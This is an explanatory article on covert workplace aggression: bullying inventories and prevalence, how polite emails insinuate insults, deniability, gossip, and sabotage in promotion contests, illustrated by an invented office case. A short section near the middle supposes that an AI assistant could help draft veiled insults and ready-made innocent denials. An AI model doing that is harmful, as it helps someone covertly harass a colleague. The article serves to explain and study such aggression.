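# AI assistance for covert workplace aggression and reputational sabotage

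## Covert aggression at work and how researchers measure it

Covert workplace aggression is behaviour meant to harm a colleague while hiding either the intent or the author. Examples include a polite insult, a slanted evaluation, a withheld invitation and a complaint made in bad faith, all of which can look like ordinary, legitimate office conduct. Psychologists have studied this behaviour since the 1980s, mostly as part of workplace bullying. AI assistants are a newer concern because much of this aggression takes the form of writing, which they do well. No study appears to have measured how often people use them for this purpose, so the evidence comes from research on bullying and experiments on related problems.

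An invented case shows why covert aggression is hard to identify. Ines is an analyst, and her colleague Daniel wants her out of the department. In early March he replies to one of her reports, copying in their manager, that it is good to see her getting to grips with the basics. Two weeks later he leaves her off the invitation to a planning meeting. In April he sends her figures she needs only on the evening before her deadline. In May he writes in a peer review that she is still developing her judgement, and at the end of the month he courteously tells human resources that he is worried about her tone with junior staff. If anyone asked, Daniel could call these a compliment, an oversight, a busy week, honest feedback and a duty of care.

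Kent, Jordan and Troth, in *Cognitively Processing Covert Aggression from a Target's Perspective*, describe covert aggression as "subversive" and "mal-intended" behaviour intended to undermine a person's social confidence and capabilities at work. This definition includes intent, which neither Ines nor an investigator can observe directly. Much of the research on measurement is an attempt to work around this problem.

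### Leymann's inventory

Heinz Leymann, a German-born psychologist who worked in Sweden, treated repetition as the defining feature of mobbing. In *Mobbing and Psychological Terror at Workplaces*, Leymann (1990) defined mobbing as "hostile and unethical communication" that one or more people direct systematically, usually at a single person. He wrote that many of the acts are common in everyday life and cause harm through consistent use over a long period. In *El Contenido y Desarrollo del Mobbing en el Trabajo*, the Spanish translation of a later article, Leymann (1996) wrote that mobbing differs from ordinary conflict in its frequency and duration, not in what people do or how they do it. He borrowed the word from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who had used it for groups of small animals attacking a larger one. He avoided "bullying" because it suggested physical aggression, while much of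 the behavior he found among adults at work was discreet.

Accounts of Leymann's threshold differ. In 1990 he described acts occurring "almost every day" for at least six months, and by 1996 he required at least one act a week for at least six months. Some secondary accounts give a year, probably because his questionnaire, the Leymann Inventory of Psychological Terror, asks respondents about the previous twelve months. Langevin, François and colleagues (2012) explain in *Leymann inventory of psychological terror (LIPT)* that respondents report on twelve months but count as exposed only if at least one of the listed acts happened to them weekly for six months.

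The inventory contains 45 acts, which Leymann drew from more than 300 interviews in the 1980s. According to the Heinz Leymann Memorial Website, he began by interviewing psychiatrists, personnel consultants and union representatives who had dealt with victims, so the list may lean towards cases serious enough to reach a professional. He sorted the acts into five groups by their effect on the target. The counts below are Langevin and colleagues' figures for the German version.

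| What the acts affect | Number of acts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The target's chance to communicate | 11 | Constant interruption, verbal attacks over work tasks |
| Social contact | 5 | Colleagues stop speaking to the target, a room far from everyone else |
| Reputation among colleagues | 15 | Gossip, ridicule |
| The work itself | 7 | No tasks at all, or meaningless ones |
| Physical health | 7 | Dangerous tasks, threats, sexual harassment |

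A third of the 45 acts on Leymann's list concern reputation. Physical violence is on the list, but Leymann found it very rarely at work. Most of the wording is mundane. Stadt Braunschweig's *Sind Sie betroffen?*, a German self-check based on the same acts, includes constant criticism of one's work and dismissive looks. The list describes northern Europe in particular. Leymann expected people elsewhere to use other acts and drop some of these, and interviews in southern Germany found additional acts.

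One of Leymann's cases shows how small acts can build a record against the target. Leif, a Danish repairman in a Norwegian factory, demanded that his workmates stop joking about his accent. They responded by sending him to machines that did not need repairing. Foremen who did not know about the joke saw him turning up in the wrong places, and he gained a reputation as "The Mad Dane". His work also got worse, and management admonished him and moved him to less skilled tasks. After long periods of sick leave, he lost his job and could not find another.

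Leymann divided this course into four phases: an original conflict, the mobbing itself, the intervention of management, and expulsion from working life. In his cases, management's intervention often made things worse for the target, because managers adopted the co-workers' view and read the target's defensive behaviour as a personality problem.

By Leymann's rule, Ines has not suffered mobbing, because five acts in three months are too few over too short a period. A validation study by Langevin and colleagues, covering 7,694 employees in south-east France, suggests that the rule would also exclude many other people who feel targeted. The rule identified only 40% of those who said they had suffered psychological violence at work, and it excluded 97% of those who said they had not. People's own judgement can be wrong too, but a rule strict enough to exclude passing quarrels in this way will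 also miss a patient aggressor who acts every few weeks.

### Asking about bullying and asking about acts

Researchers now measure bullying in two main ways. In self-labelling, respondents usually read a definition of bullying and say whether it has happened to them. In the behavioural method, they say how often they have experienced each negative act on a list, where none of the acts is labelled as bullying.

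The best-known list is the Negative Acts Questionnaire. Ståle Einarsen and colleagues developed it in 1994 and revised it in 2009 as the NAQ-R, according to *The prevalence and mental health correlates of exposure to offensive behaviours*, a national survey of Hungary. Respondents to the NAQ-R rate how often they experienced each of 22 acts in the past six months, from "never" to "daily". Researchers in this tradition separate work-related acts from person-related ones. *Nothing personal, it’s the organization!* (Galanaki, Papalexandris and colleagues, 2024) quotes examples of each. Work-related acts include persistent criticism and assigning someone too many tasks, or too few or too simple ones. Person-related acts include slander, social isolation and insinuations about someone's mental health.

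Estimates of how common workplace bullying is depend on how researchers measure it. Lange, Burr and colleagues (2018), in *Workplace bullying among employees in Germany*, cite a meta-analysis in which average prevalence was 11.3% when people were given a definition and asked whether they had been bullied, and 14.8% when they were given a list of acts. *Socioeconomic Determinants of Bullying in the Workplace* reports 5.9% and 9.0% for the same two methods in one Japanese dataset. The gap was wider among people in treatment for common mental disorders. In *Clinical Characteristics of Patients Seeking Treatment for Common Mental Disorders*, a short version of the NAQ classed 25.8% as exposed to bullying, while about 14% said bullying was happening at their current workplace.

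The difference matters a good deal for covert aggression. Ines could report that a colleague had withheld information from her long before she was ready to say that he was bullying her. *Prevalence of bullying in academic medical libraries in the United States* is consistent with this, though its sample was small. The librarians reported insidious acts more often than overt ones, and 69% said they had experienced no bullying, more than their questionnaire scores implied.

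A list of acts does not capture whether the target was in a weaker position than the perpetrator. Many definitions require this imbalance, and *Assessing Workplace Bullying and Its Outcomes* treats it as a neglected part of the problem. The list also does not establish intent, so Daniel's late figures look the same on the form as late figures from a colleague with too much to do. Researchers still disagree about whether intent should be part of the definition.

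### Why aggressors prefer covert means

Björkqvist, Österman and Lagerspetz (1994), in *Sex differences in covert aggression among adults*, used what they called the effect/danger ratio to explain why people choose covert aggression. Someone who wants to hurt a colleague estimates how much harm an act will do and how much danger it will put them in, then looks for a large effect at little risk. If Daniel shouted at Ines in a meeting, he might hurt her badly, but there would be witnesses and he could expect a reprimand. A cool sentence in a peer review may eventually hurt her as much, and he can defend it as his honest opinion.

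Anything that lowers the danger therefore makes aggression more attractive, even if it does not increase the harm. The ratio is a theory of motive, however, and questionnaires cannot measure it directly. Surveys can show whether people at work see more of the low-risk kinds of aggression than of the open kind.

Kaukiainen, Salmivalli and colleagues (2001), in *Overt and covert aggression in work settings*, looked at this with 169 public-sector employees, most of them between 30 and 50 years old, in workplaces that were mainly male, mainly female or mixed. The participants completed a questionnaire on the aggression they had observed and experienced, which covered four types:

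- direct overt aggression, such as shouting or open insults;
- indirect manipulative aggression, in which the aggressor works through other people, for example by spreading a false rumour;
- covert insinuative aggression, such as hints and meaningful looks;
- rational-appearing aggression, which presents hostility as reasonable professional conduct, for example unfair criticism in neutral language.

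Participants saw indirect manipulative aggression and rational-appearing aggression as the most common types. The effect/danger ratio predicts this, since an aggressor accused of either can offer a defence. Men in mainly male workplaces appeared to use more of every type than men in mainly female ones, while women's aggression did not vary with the sex of their coworkers.

The sample was small, and the results reflect employees' perceptions, which could be wrong in either direction. Effective covert aggression may go unnoticed, which would make it look rarer than it is. People can also mistake fair criticism for an attack, which would inflate the count of rational-appearing aggression. Employees who saw themselves as victims had significantly more psychosocial problems and physical symptoms than the others, and they blamed the aggression for them, but a single questionnaire cannot show whether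 the aggression or the health problems came first.

### How common bullying is

A single figure for the prevalence of bullying means little unless the reader knows how researchers measured it. Galanaki and colleagues cite an international review in which rates ranged from 1% to 55%. The reviewers attributed this spread to differences in how and where researchers measured bullying.

In a sample of 4,143 employees in Germany, Lange and colleagues found that the rate varied sixfold depending on the definition. It was 17.1% when they counted everyone who said that co-workers or superiors frequently criticised them unjustly, hassled them or showed them up in front of others. It fell to 6.7% when they counted only people to whom this happened at least weekly over six months, and to 2.9% when they also excluded mistreatment by superiors. In Leymann's Swedish survey of about 2,400 employees, which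 used his strict rule, the rate was 3.5%. Rates also vary with how participants are recruited. In the meta-analysis that Lange and colleagues cite, self-labelling gave an average of 15.5% in non-random samples and 9.3% in random ones.

In northern Europe, a few per cent of employees seem to face hostile acts every week, and perhaps one in six does by a looser definition. These figures count open and covert acts together.

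People report being bullied at work far more often than they report bullying others. *Not all workplace bullying perpetrators are alike* (Sun, Özer and Escartín, 2026) cites a review of 50 studies in which about 4% of respondents labelled themselves as perpetrators and about 8% admitted to acts on a list of bullying behaviours. In the paper's own sample of 2,359 employees, mostly in Türkiye and Spain, 725 reported being bullied and 200 reported bullying others. One perpetrator can have several targets, which would explain part of the difference. Some people presumably lie, and others may regard what they did as management or fair comment.

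Of those 200 self-reported perpetrators, 149 were also targets, which makes it harder to divide employees into bullies and victims. Investigators should be slow to rule out that someone who behaved badly was also a victim, or to assume that a victim did nothing wrong.

### Effects on health

Leymann estimated that mobbing was a background factor in 10% to 15% of Swedish suicides, but the figure came from a preliminary investigation. He conceded that he based his account of mobbing's effects on clinical experience and did not yet have statistics. Later evidence is much firmer, though it supports more modest claims about harm.

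The most careful study so far is *Onset of exposure to workplace bullying and incident treatment with psychotropic medication* (Holmgren, Sørensen and colleagues, 2026). Assigning workers to be bullied would be unethical, so the researchers arranged existing Swedish and Danish data to resemble a trial. They began with 25,309 employees who had reported no bullying in a first survey and had received no prescription for psychotropic drugs in the three years before a second survey, which took place two years after the first. In the second survey, 1,490 of them reported bullying. The researchers then used national prescription registers to identify who started medication during the following two years.

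Employees who had become targets started antidepressants at a rate about 55% higher than that of comparable colleagues (hazard ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.09). For those who reported bullying at least monthly, the hazard ratio was 2.10. The result for psychotropic drugs of any kind was weaker and, after full adjustment, compatible with no effect. Only 465 people in the whole sample, fewer than 2%, began antidepressants.

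Using registers is a strength because most earlier studies relied on the same people to report both the bullying and the illness. Verkuil, Atasayi and Molendijk (2015), in *Workplace Bullying and Mental Health*, pooled longitudinal studies of that kind with 54,450 participants and found a correlation of 0.21 between bullying and later mental health complaints, and of 0.18 between poor mental health and later bullying. Pooled odds ratios also show an association in both directions. *Chronic Occupational Stress and Immune–Inflammatory Dysregulation* gives 1.68 for mental health problems after bullying, and *Mental Health Problems as a Risk Factor for Workplace Bullying* gives 1.74 for bullying after mental health problems.

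The reverse link may arise because aggressors pick on people who are already struggling, or because distress makes ambiguous acts look hostile. Holmgren and colleagues dealt with this as well as survey data allow by adjusting for earlier depressive symptoms, and their estimates stayed similar when they left out everyone with clinical levels of depression at the start. However, their sample included only people who were in work at both surveys, so it would have missed anyone who, like Leif, had lost their job in between. The surveys support the view that sustained hostility at work can damage health, but because they asked about bullying or "personal persecution" in general, they cannot show whether five polite acts of hostility do as much harm as five open ones.

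### Assistants and text classifiers

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model, which is trained first to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text and then to follow instructions. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the assistant drafts or rewrites a text, gives advice or, if it has access to email or a calendar, acts on the user's behalf. A text classifier has a narrower use. It gives a piece of text a label or a score, such as the probability that a message is abusive, usually after training on examples that people have labelled. An employer sets a threshold, and the classifier flags messages that score above it. It works only from the text it receives, which in Ines's case might include Daniel's peer review but not the invitation he never sent her.

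## How a polite message can insult

Suppose Ines asks Daniel which months his figures cover, and he replies, "As I explained in my last email, they run from January to March." The reply answers her question and contains no rude words. Many people write such sentences without meaning harm. Ines may still be right to feel insulted, because readers work out what a message means from more than its words.

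### From harmless words to a hostile meaning

Taken literally, the reply gives Ines the months and adds that Daniel has told her before. She didn't ask for the second part. Readers generally assume that people say things for a reason, so a remark with no obvious purpose makes them look for one. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) shows this with the polite request "If you could pass the salt, that would be awesome." As a statement it is irrelevant and exaggerated, so the listener concludes that the speaker wants the salt. Ines can reason the same way. Daniel may have mentioned the earlier email to help her find the details, or he may be telling her that she doesn't read properly.

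She can judge the remark partly by their history. If the subject has never come up before, the natural reading is that Daniel meant to help. If he has spent the spring hinting that she is a beginner, the remark looks like another hint.

Copying someone in can also make a polite reply insulting. Ines gains nothing from having their manager see Daniel's reply. If he copies the manager in, he tells someone with power over her that she had to ask twice, and she has to answer in front of the manager.

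She then concludes that he is calling her careless. Because he never wrote that, he can deny meaning it. In *Just saying, just kidding*, Camp describes this as the basic structure of insinuation, in which a speaker says something literally innocuous to convey a risky message and, if challenged, claims to have been "just saying" the innocuous part. The hearer infers the risky message through assumptions that Camp calls "implicit, nuanced, and local". These may be obvious to the people involved, but they are hard to prove to anyone else.

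| Setting | How Ines might read the reply | How the manager might read it |
|---|---|---|
| First exchange on the subject, sent to Ines alone | A pointer to an email she missed | Does not see it |
| First exchange, manager copied in | A little embarrassing, perhaps thoughtless | An ordinary reply |
| After months of similar remarks, sent to Ines alone | Another dig | An ordinary reply, if Ines forwards it |
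| After months of similar remarks, manager copied in | A public claim that she doesn't read her emails | Ines had to ask twice |

In the last case, both readers can be reasonable, because they give the same words the same weight and differ only in what they knew beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile colleague is twice as likely as a friendly one to mention the earlier email. If the manager initially sees a 10% chance that Daniel is hostile to Ines, the reply should raise that estimate to about 18%. If Ines already puts the chance at 50%, the reply should raise her estimate to about 67%.

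Without settling what Daniel meant, an investigator can check whether his last email did explain the months. If it didn't, Daniel can't defend the reply as a plain reminder.

### Why people hint

To explain why people hint, Pinker and colleagues describe a driver who wants to bribe a police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. Suppose a bribe costs $50, a ticket $200 and an arrest the equivalent of $5,000, and half of all officers are honest. Saying nothing costs the driver $200. An open offer costs $50 with a corrupt officer and $5,000 with an honest one, or $2,525 on average. If corrupt officers accept a hint and honest ones ignore it and write the ticket, hinting costs $50 with a corrupt officer and $200 with an honest one, or $125 on average.

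In general, if *q* is the share of honest officers and *c*₀, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the bribe, the ticket and the arrest, the expected costs are:

- silence: *c*₁
- an open offer: *q**c*₂ + (1 − *q*)*c*₀
- a hint: *q**c*₁ + (1 − *q*)*c*₀

Hinting at a bribe is the driver's best option when some officers are corrupt and others honest, and when the driver would rather pay a bribe than get a ticket and rather get a ticket than be arrested. But a corrupt officer must also be willing to accept a remark that is too vague for an honest one to act on. If both kinds of officer were equally likely to respond to a given remark, and that likelihood rose steadily with directness, the driver would do best either to say nothing or to make an open offer. Honest officers don't act on vague remarks because innocent drivers sometimes say the same things, and a failed arrest could expose the officer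 to a charge of false arrest.

The paper covers bribes, threats and sexual advances, but its reasoning seems to extend to insults. Daniel needs a remark direct enough for Ines to feel but too indirect for human resources to punish. Human resources will hesitate for much the same reason as the honest officer, because many innocent people refer to their last email. A hint improves the effect/danger ratio because it keeps much of the effect and removes most of the danger.

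People also hint when nobody is fooled. Pinker and colleagues suggest that listeners treat an explicit statement as certain but a hint as slightly uncertain, even if they are 99% sure what it means. That small gap lets both sides carry on as before, so deniability "doesn't have to be plausible, only possible". They also argue that people speak as if to an imagined audience. An explicit insult keeps its meaning when someone overhears or repeats it, but a hint depends on context, so a denial may persuade outsiders even if the hearer knows better. With email that audience is real, because anyone can forward Daniel's exact words to people who don't know the history that made them insulting.

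### Whether a denial has to be believable

Ines asks Daniel whether he was calling her careless. He says he only thought the earlier email might be useful, and she doesn't believe him. Philosophers disagree about what protects him here.

Camp argues that a denial works if a reasonable person with different background assumptions could have taken the words and the conversation so far to mean something else, even if that meaning isn't the most likely one. Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn’t mean to suggest anything like that!*, likewise connects deniability with the speaker's ability to reconstruct the context. Camp rejects the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's claim that nobody can hold a speaker responsible for an insinuation. In Camp's view, the speaker is responsible if every reasonable reading carries the same objectionable message.

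Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou define deniability by what the hearer is entitled to do. Peet (2024) quotes their two definitions in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*. Under the simpler one, a speaker has deniability if the audience would not know what she meant once she denied it. Under the other, she has it if the audience could no longer properly treat the alleged meaning as a reason for actions or emotions. Under either definition, an implausible denial can still succeed, because the audience can find it implausible without knowing that it is false. Dinges and Zakkou distinguish deniability from "untouchability", where acting would be unwise for practical reasons. If Daniel controlled Ines's bonus, she might know exactly what he meant and still keep quiet.

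Peet agrees that the protection comes from a gap in the hearer's knowledge but doubts that the denial creates it. Ines knew before she asked that Daniel would deny it whether or not he was guilty, so she learned nothing from his answer. In Peet's view, the gap existed as soon as Daniel wrote the reply.

Peet compares the problem to a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom bought tickets. Any one spectator is 99% likely to have sneaked in, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis, because he could easily be one of the ten. Hints can leave a listener in a similar position. According to Peet, most people presented with a veiled bribe in Lee and Pinker's *Rationales for Indirect Speech* were 99% sure that it was a bribe. On this view, Ines could be nearly sure about Daniel without being entitled to hold him responsible. She could still take precautions, such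 as keeping copies.

Berstler argues in *Non-Epistemic Deniability* that someone in Ines's position might know exactly what Daniel meant and still be unable to say so. Some groups keep their official conversation courteous but tolerate hostility that is only hinted at. Berstler's example is a professor who tells a rival, "Of course, you wouldn't like this job candidate," implying that he is too narrow-minded to see the appeal. He could tell her that he was hurt if she had said this openly, but because she only hinted at it, the group's norms forbid him to treat it as something she said. A student or dean who overheard them might notice the hostility but understand little more.

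These accounts suggest different steps for investigators. If Ines lacks knowledge, they may find it in older emails or get it from other witnesses. If a social rule is keeping her and her colleagues quiet, more evidence will not change what they can say in a meeting, but they might speak in a confidential interview. Both problems could easily arise in the same office.

Few experiments have tested how people react to denials. Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023), in *Communication and deniability*, gave 507 online participants short stories in which a speaker's answer left a false impression. In one, Thelma asks Tommy where he was, and he says he went to the laundry room. She later hears that he spent the afternoon with a woman called Sara. In some versions, he then claims he only meant that he had been helping Sara with the washing machine. When the speaker had a motive to mislead, the odds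 of a higher blame rating were about 1.9 times as high, but the denial had no significant effect on blame. In a second experiment, with 752 participants, people were more willing than the researchers expected to reinterpret the speaker's words after learning that their first reading was false.

The stories were about misleading answers, so the results may not apply to insults. If they do, a denial would do little to improve Ines's opinion of Daniel, even if it saved him from a reprimand.

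Objecting is also risky. As Camp points out, a target who spells out the insult is the first person to put it into words, and the speaker can reply, "You said it, not me." In MIT's *Why bother with plausible deniability?* (2026), Berstler recommends becoming "rhetorically clever" and answering one hint with another. That may work in a meeting, but a hint in an email gives Daniel something to show human resources. Camp also suggests taking the message literally. Ines could ask which email he means, which is hard to hold against her and tests whether the email exists.

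### Rude emails and unanswered ones

Like the bullying questionnaires, research on email incivility measures what employees experienced rather than what the sender meant. Lim and Teo (2009), in *Mind your E-manners*, define incivility as a breach of workplace norms of mutual respect, with or without intent to harm. They asked 192 employees in Singapore's banking and finance industry how often their immediate supervisor had done each of 14 things by email in the past year. Seven were active, such as making demeaning remarks or shouting in capital letters, and seven were passive, such as ignoring a request or never replying.

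Although 91% reported some incivility from their supervisor, the average score was only 1.55 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("all the time"), so for most people it was occasional. Among those who had experienced incivility, 62% of employees with male supervisors had received condescending emails, compared with 28% of those with female supervisors. Female supervisors more often failed to reply at all, which 80% of their employees reported, compared with fewer than 45% of those working for men.

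Active incivility was more strongly associated with attitudes to work than passive incivility was. For commitment to the organisation, the regression coefficients were −0.57 for active incivility and −0.10 for passive incivility, the latter not statistically significant. For job satisfaction, they were −0.49 and −0.23. Passive incivility was significantly associated with wanting to quit. As with Kaukiainen and colleagues' survey, a single questionnaire cannot show whether the incivility or the attitudes came first.

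Later work gives passive incivility a larger role. In the two studies in *Put you down versus tune you out*, Yuan and colleagues surveyed employees about rude emails and asked how they had judged one incident. PsyPost's *Study links certain forms of email incivility to insomnia* (2021) quotes the researchers as saying that active incivility did not predict the well-being outcomes they measured, which leaves the passive kind as the one linked to insomnia. They thought active incivility might instead do harm by provoking people to retaliate. This need not contradict Lim and Teo, who measured attitudes to work, not sleep. Unlike an open insult, an unanswered email may also leave people wondering what the silence means.

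Neither category fits Daniel's reply well. It would count as active incivility only if Ines had already decided it was condescending. The passive items, like the acts in bullying questionnaires, don't establish intent, because a disorganised supervisor might also cancel meetings by email at short notice or use email for discussions that should happen face to face.

### When readers get the tone wrong

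Ines could also be mistaken, since people are often indirect out of tact or caution. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025) gives the example of someone who is thrilled by an election result but calls it "interesting" in case the listener feels differently.

The best-known evidence on misread email was published in 2005 by Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues. Vickers describes one of their studies, in which 30 pairs of students were given statements to pass on, half of them sarcastic and half serious. Some students emailed the statements and others recorded them. Listeners identified the tone correctly 73% of the time. The Chicago Maroon reports that email recipients were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and were unaware of their mistakes.

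Senders were overconfident too. NYU Stern attributes this to egocentrism, meaning that each person reads the message from their own perspective, without tone of voice or facial expressions to guide them. The Psychologist reports that senders became better at judging how likely the recipient was to miss their sarcasm when they first read the message aloud in a neutral tone. So Daniel could have sounded colder than he intended without realising it.

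These studies do not show that targets are generally oversensitive, because readers who guess will miss sarcasm as well as imagine it. The students were also passing on statements from a list, whereas Ines has months of experience with Daniel. That experience could make her a better judge of him, or it could lead her to expect hostility in everything he writes. Either way, her certainty is weak evidence. An investigator will usually learn more from what happened before the email than from rereading it.

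### What an assistant would need to know

None of these studies tested AI assistants, but the theories suggest that an assistant could help word a veiled insult by removing anything openly rude, choosing a professional tone and making sure the sentence has a harmless literal meaning. If someone objects, it could also write an innocent explanation. These tasks draw on general knowledge of language, which assistants have extensively.

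To turn a reference to an earlier email into an insult, Daniel has to know what Ines is sensitive about, how she will read his words after the past few months, and whose opinion matters to her. An assistant learns these things only if he describes them, pastes in earlier messages or gives it access to his mailbox, and even the mailbox won't contain what people said in meetings. He can also keep the hostile part from the assistant, for example by asking only for a more professional version of his reply and then copying in the manager himself.

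If Ines asks an assistant whether the reply was hostile and shows it only the email, the assistant is in much the same position as the manager. So is a classifier trained to spot condescension. If she adds the earlier messages and explains what happened between them, the assistant can make a better-informed judgement, but it will be relying partly on her side of the story.

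## How colleagues damage each other's reputations and careers

Ines can read Daniel's reply and judge it for herself, but her career depends more on what he tells other people, such as her manager, a promotion panel or a future employer. Psychologists call a sustained effort to damage someone in this way social undermining. *Social undermining in the workplace* (Duffy, Ganster and Pagon, 2002) defined it as behaviour intended to hinder, over time, a person's "positive interpersonal relationships, work-related success, and favorable reputation". The words "over time" exclude a single harsh review.

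They tested the idea on police officers in Slovenia, looking at both the undermining and the support officers experienced at work. In most cases, undermining was more strongly associated with how the officers fared than support was. In the University of Arkansas' *Good Cop/Bad Cop Supervisors Reduce Employee Productivity*, Ganster suggests that undermining by a supervisor is especially threatening because it signals that support may be about to end. As with the bullying surveys, the associations don't show whether the undermining came before or after the differences in how officers fared.

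Undermining seems to affect people more when they are the only target. Duffy, Ganster and colleagues found in *The social context of undermining behavior at work* that people reacted most strongly to undermining when those around them faced little of it. If Daniel is pleasant to everyone else, Ines is in that position, and her colleagues have had no similar experience with him that would make them believe her.

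Envy is one motive for undermining colleagues. In studies of hospital employees and student teams, Duffy, Scott and colleagues linked the two through moral disengagement, in which people make excuses for setting aside their own standards. The link was stronger among people who felt little attachment to their coworkers.

### Where a reputation is recorded

A person's reputation at work spreads through several kinds of ordinary documents and conversations. These differ in who sees or hears them and what an investigator could check them against.

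| Channel | Main audience | What the target usually sees | What an investigator can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer feedback | Her manager | A summary, often without names | The work itself, other reviewers' comments |
| Appraisal | Managers, human resources | The final text | Earlier appraisals, records of output |
| Reference | A prospective employer | Often nothing | Appraisals from the same period |
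| Gossip | Colleagues | Nothing, or a change in how people treat her | Emails, witnesses |
| Meeting notes | Attendees and people who were absent | The notes, if she is on the list | Drafts, recordings, other people's notes |
| Credit for work | Managers, clients | The finished report or presentation | Dated files and earlier versions |

A formal grievance is another channel, with rules of its own.

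A colleague's remark can also pass into an appraisal and then into a reference. Daniel wrote in May that Ines was still developing her judgement. Her manager may remember the phrase in December and write in her appraisal that judgement is an area to work on. Two years later, someone drafting a reference may read that appraisal. It doesn't mention Daniel, so his opinion looks like the manager's.

Gossip is hard to study because researchers rarely have written records of it. In *Have You Heard?*, Mitra and Gilbert (2012) used the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The archive contains 517,431 messages sent by 151 people. Mitra and Gilbert removed duplicates, messages whose sender's rank was unknown, and some others, which left 49,393. Using a program, they found that 7,206 of these, or about 15%, named someone who was not a recipient.

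This definition of gossip is very broad. One example calls a colleague arrogant, but another only passes on a consultant's assessment of energy supplies. Negative gossip was 2.7 times as common as positive gossip, though many messages were neutral. The software scored the whole text, so a gloomy email about a power shortage could count as negative gossip without criticising anyone it named.

Gossip was about as common in business emails as in personal ones, so an investigator can't safely ignore the business ones. Among 845 emails with a single recipient, people gossiped most with colleagues of their own rank. The next most common direction was one level up, mainly from vice presidents and directors to chief executives.

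Mitra and Gilbert also concluded that an email is more likely to contain gossip if it has a small audience, but their fitted curves imply the opposite. The number of gossip emails fell in proportion to *x*⁻¹·³⁰, where *x* is the number of recipients, while the number of all emails fell faster, in proportion to *x*⁻¹·⁵⁷. At those rates, an email with ten recipients would be about 1.5 times as likely to contain gossip as an email with two. This may be because announcements to large groups often name people.

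### Two workers and one promotion

Colleagues can sabotage each other without envy or dislike. Economists use "tournament" for any scheme that rewards people by rank, including a promotion only one of them can get. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), Lazear and Rosen showed that such a scheme can motivate risk-neutral workers as efficiently as pay based on output. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), Lazear considered workers who could also harm each other's output as well as raise their own.

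In a simple version of the model, two equally able workers compete for a promotion. Each chooses an amount of effort, *e*, and an amount of sabotage, *s*. The first worker's measured output is *e*₁ − *s*₂ plus luck, and the second worker's is *e*₂ − *s*₁ plus luck. Whoever has the higher output gets the promotion, which is worth *W* more than staying put. The first worker's chance of winning therefore depends on

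(*e*₁ − *e*₂) + (*s*₁ − *s*₂).

One more unit of sabotage helps a worker exactly as much as one more unit of effort. How much it helps depends on how likely the contest is to be close. When the workers make the same choices, this likelihood is *g*(0), the density at zero of the difference in their luck. Each worker adds sabotage until the cost of one more unit equals the expected gain from it:

marginal cost of sabotage = *W* × *g*(0).

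Effort follows the same rule with its own cost.

Suppose the promotion is worth £20,000 and the difference in luck is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +10 units of output. The density is then 1/20, so an extra unit of effort or sabotage raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, which is worth £1,000. If the marginal cost of effort is £200 × *e*, each worker chooses five units of effort. If the marginal cost of sabotage is £500 × *s*, each chooses two units. Halving that cost to £250 × *s* raises sabotage to four units.

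| | Sabotage impossible | Sabotage at the original cost | Sabotage at half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per worker | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sabotage per worker | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Average output per worker | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Each worker's chance of promotion | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected gain after costs | £7,500 | £6,500 | £5,500 |

In this example, making sabotage easier leaves everyone worse off. The employer loses output, and the workers spend effort on attacks that cancel each other out. Yet neither worker would be better off stopping alone. In the last column, doing so would reduce that worker's chance of promotion from 50% to 30%.

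The model quantifies the effect/danger ratio by including the risk of punishment among the downsides of sabotage. It also includes the time and skill needed to write a convincing criticism, which an AI assistant might reduce. One remedy is to make the prize smaller, but halving it would halve both sabotage and effort.

Sabotaging one rival is less useful when there are more candidates. If five people want the job and Daniel harms Ines's chances, the other three benefit too, although he alone takes the risk. The model also leaves out grudges, so it can't explain why someone would keep attacking a colleague after the promotion had been decided.

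### Rivals who judge each other

In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm tested how people behave when they can misreport a rival's work. Their 2007 working paper describes the experiment in detail. In each of 20 sessions, eight students spent half an hour printing form letters and addressing the envelopes by hand. Each student then counted the envelopes the other seven had finished and rated the quality of one randomly chosen envelope from each on a scale from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. A postal worker, who had no stake in the result, counted all the envelopes and judged how deliverable they were.

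Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others competed in a tournament that paid an extra $25 to the highest producer. In one version of the tournament, only the supervisor's assessment affected pay, while in the other, the students' assessments of each other counted too.

| Average per student | Pay per envelope | Tournament, supervisor's assessment only | Tournament, peers' assessments count |
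|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes produced | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| After the postal worker's quality rating | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| According to the other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

With no prize at stake, the students were slightly generous to each other. When they could win by marking others down, they credited each other with about two fewer envelopes than the postal worker did. They also underrated each other a little in the tournament where doing so earned them no money, which Carpenter and colleagues attribute to an emotional response to competition.

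When peers' assessments counted, students systematically underreported the number of envelopes only for people who had produced more than they had. In nine cases, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing. Quality ratings were biased more widely. By the paper's estimates, students rated even a rival with the same output about 0.19 too low on the 0-to-1 scale. A low mark for handwriting is easier to defend than a wrong envelope count because it can pass as an opinion.

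Output also fell when peers' assessments counted, apparently because students expected unfair treatment. Only 60% of them expected the others to report their output correctly, compared with 89% across the whole experiment. Once the researchers took these expectations into account, the fall in quality-adjusted output disappeared. However, the researchers asked about expectations after the students had assessed each other, so some answers may reflect what the students had just done themselves.

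In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) found similar behaviour in a setting closer to written review. They had 144 participants draw images, submit them to exhibitions and score other people's submissions from 0 to 10. Authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. In one condition every accepted image earned a fixed reward, while in the competitive condition the successful authors shared the money.

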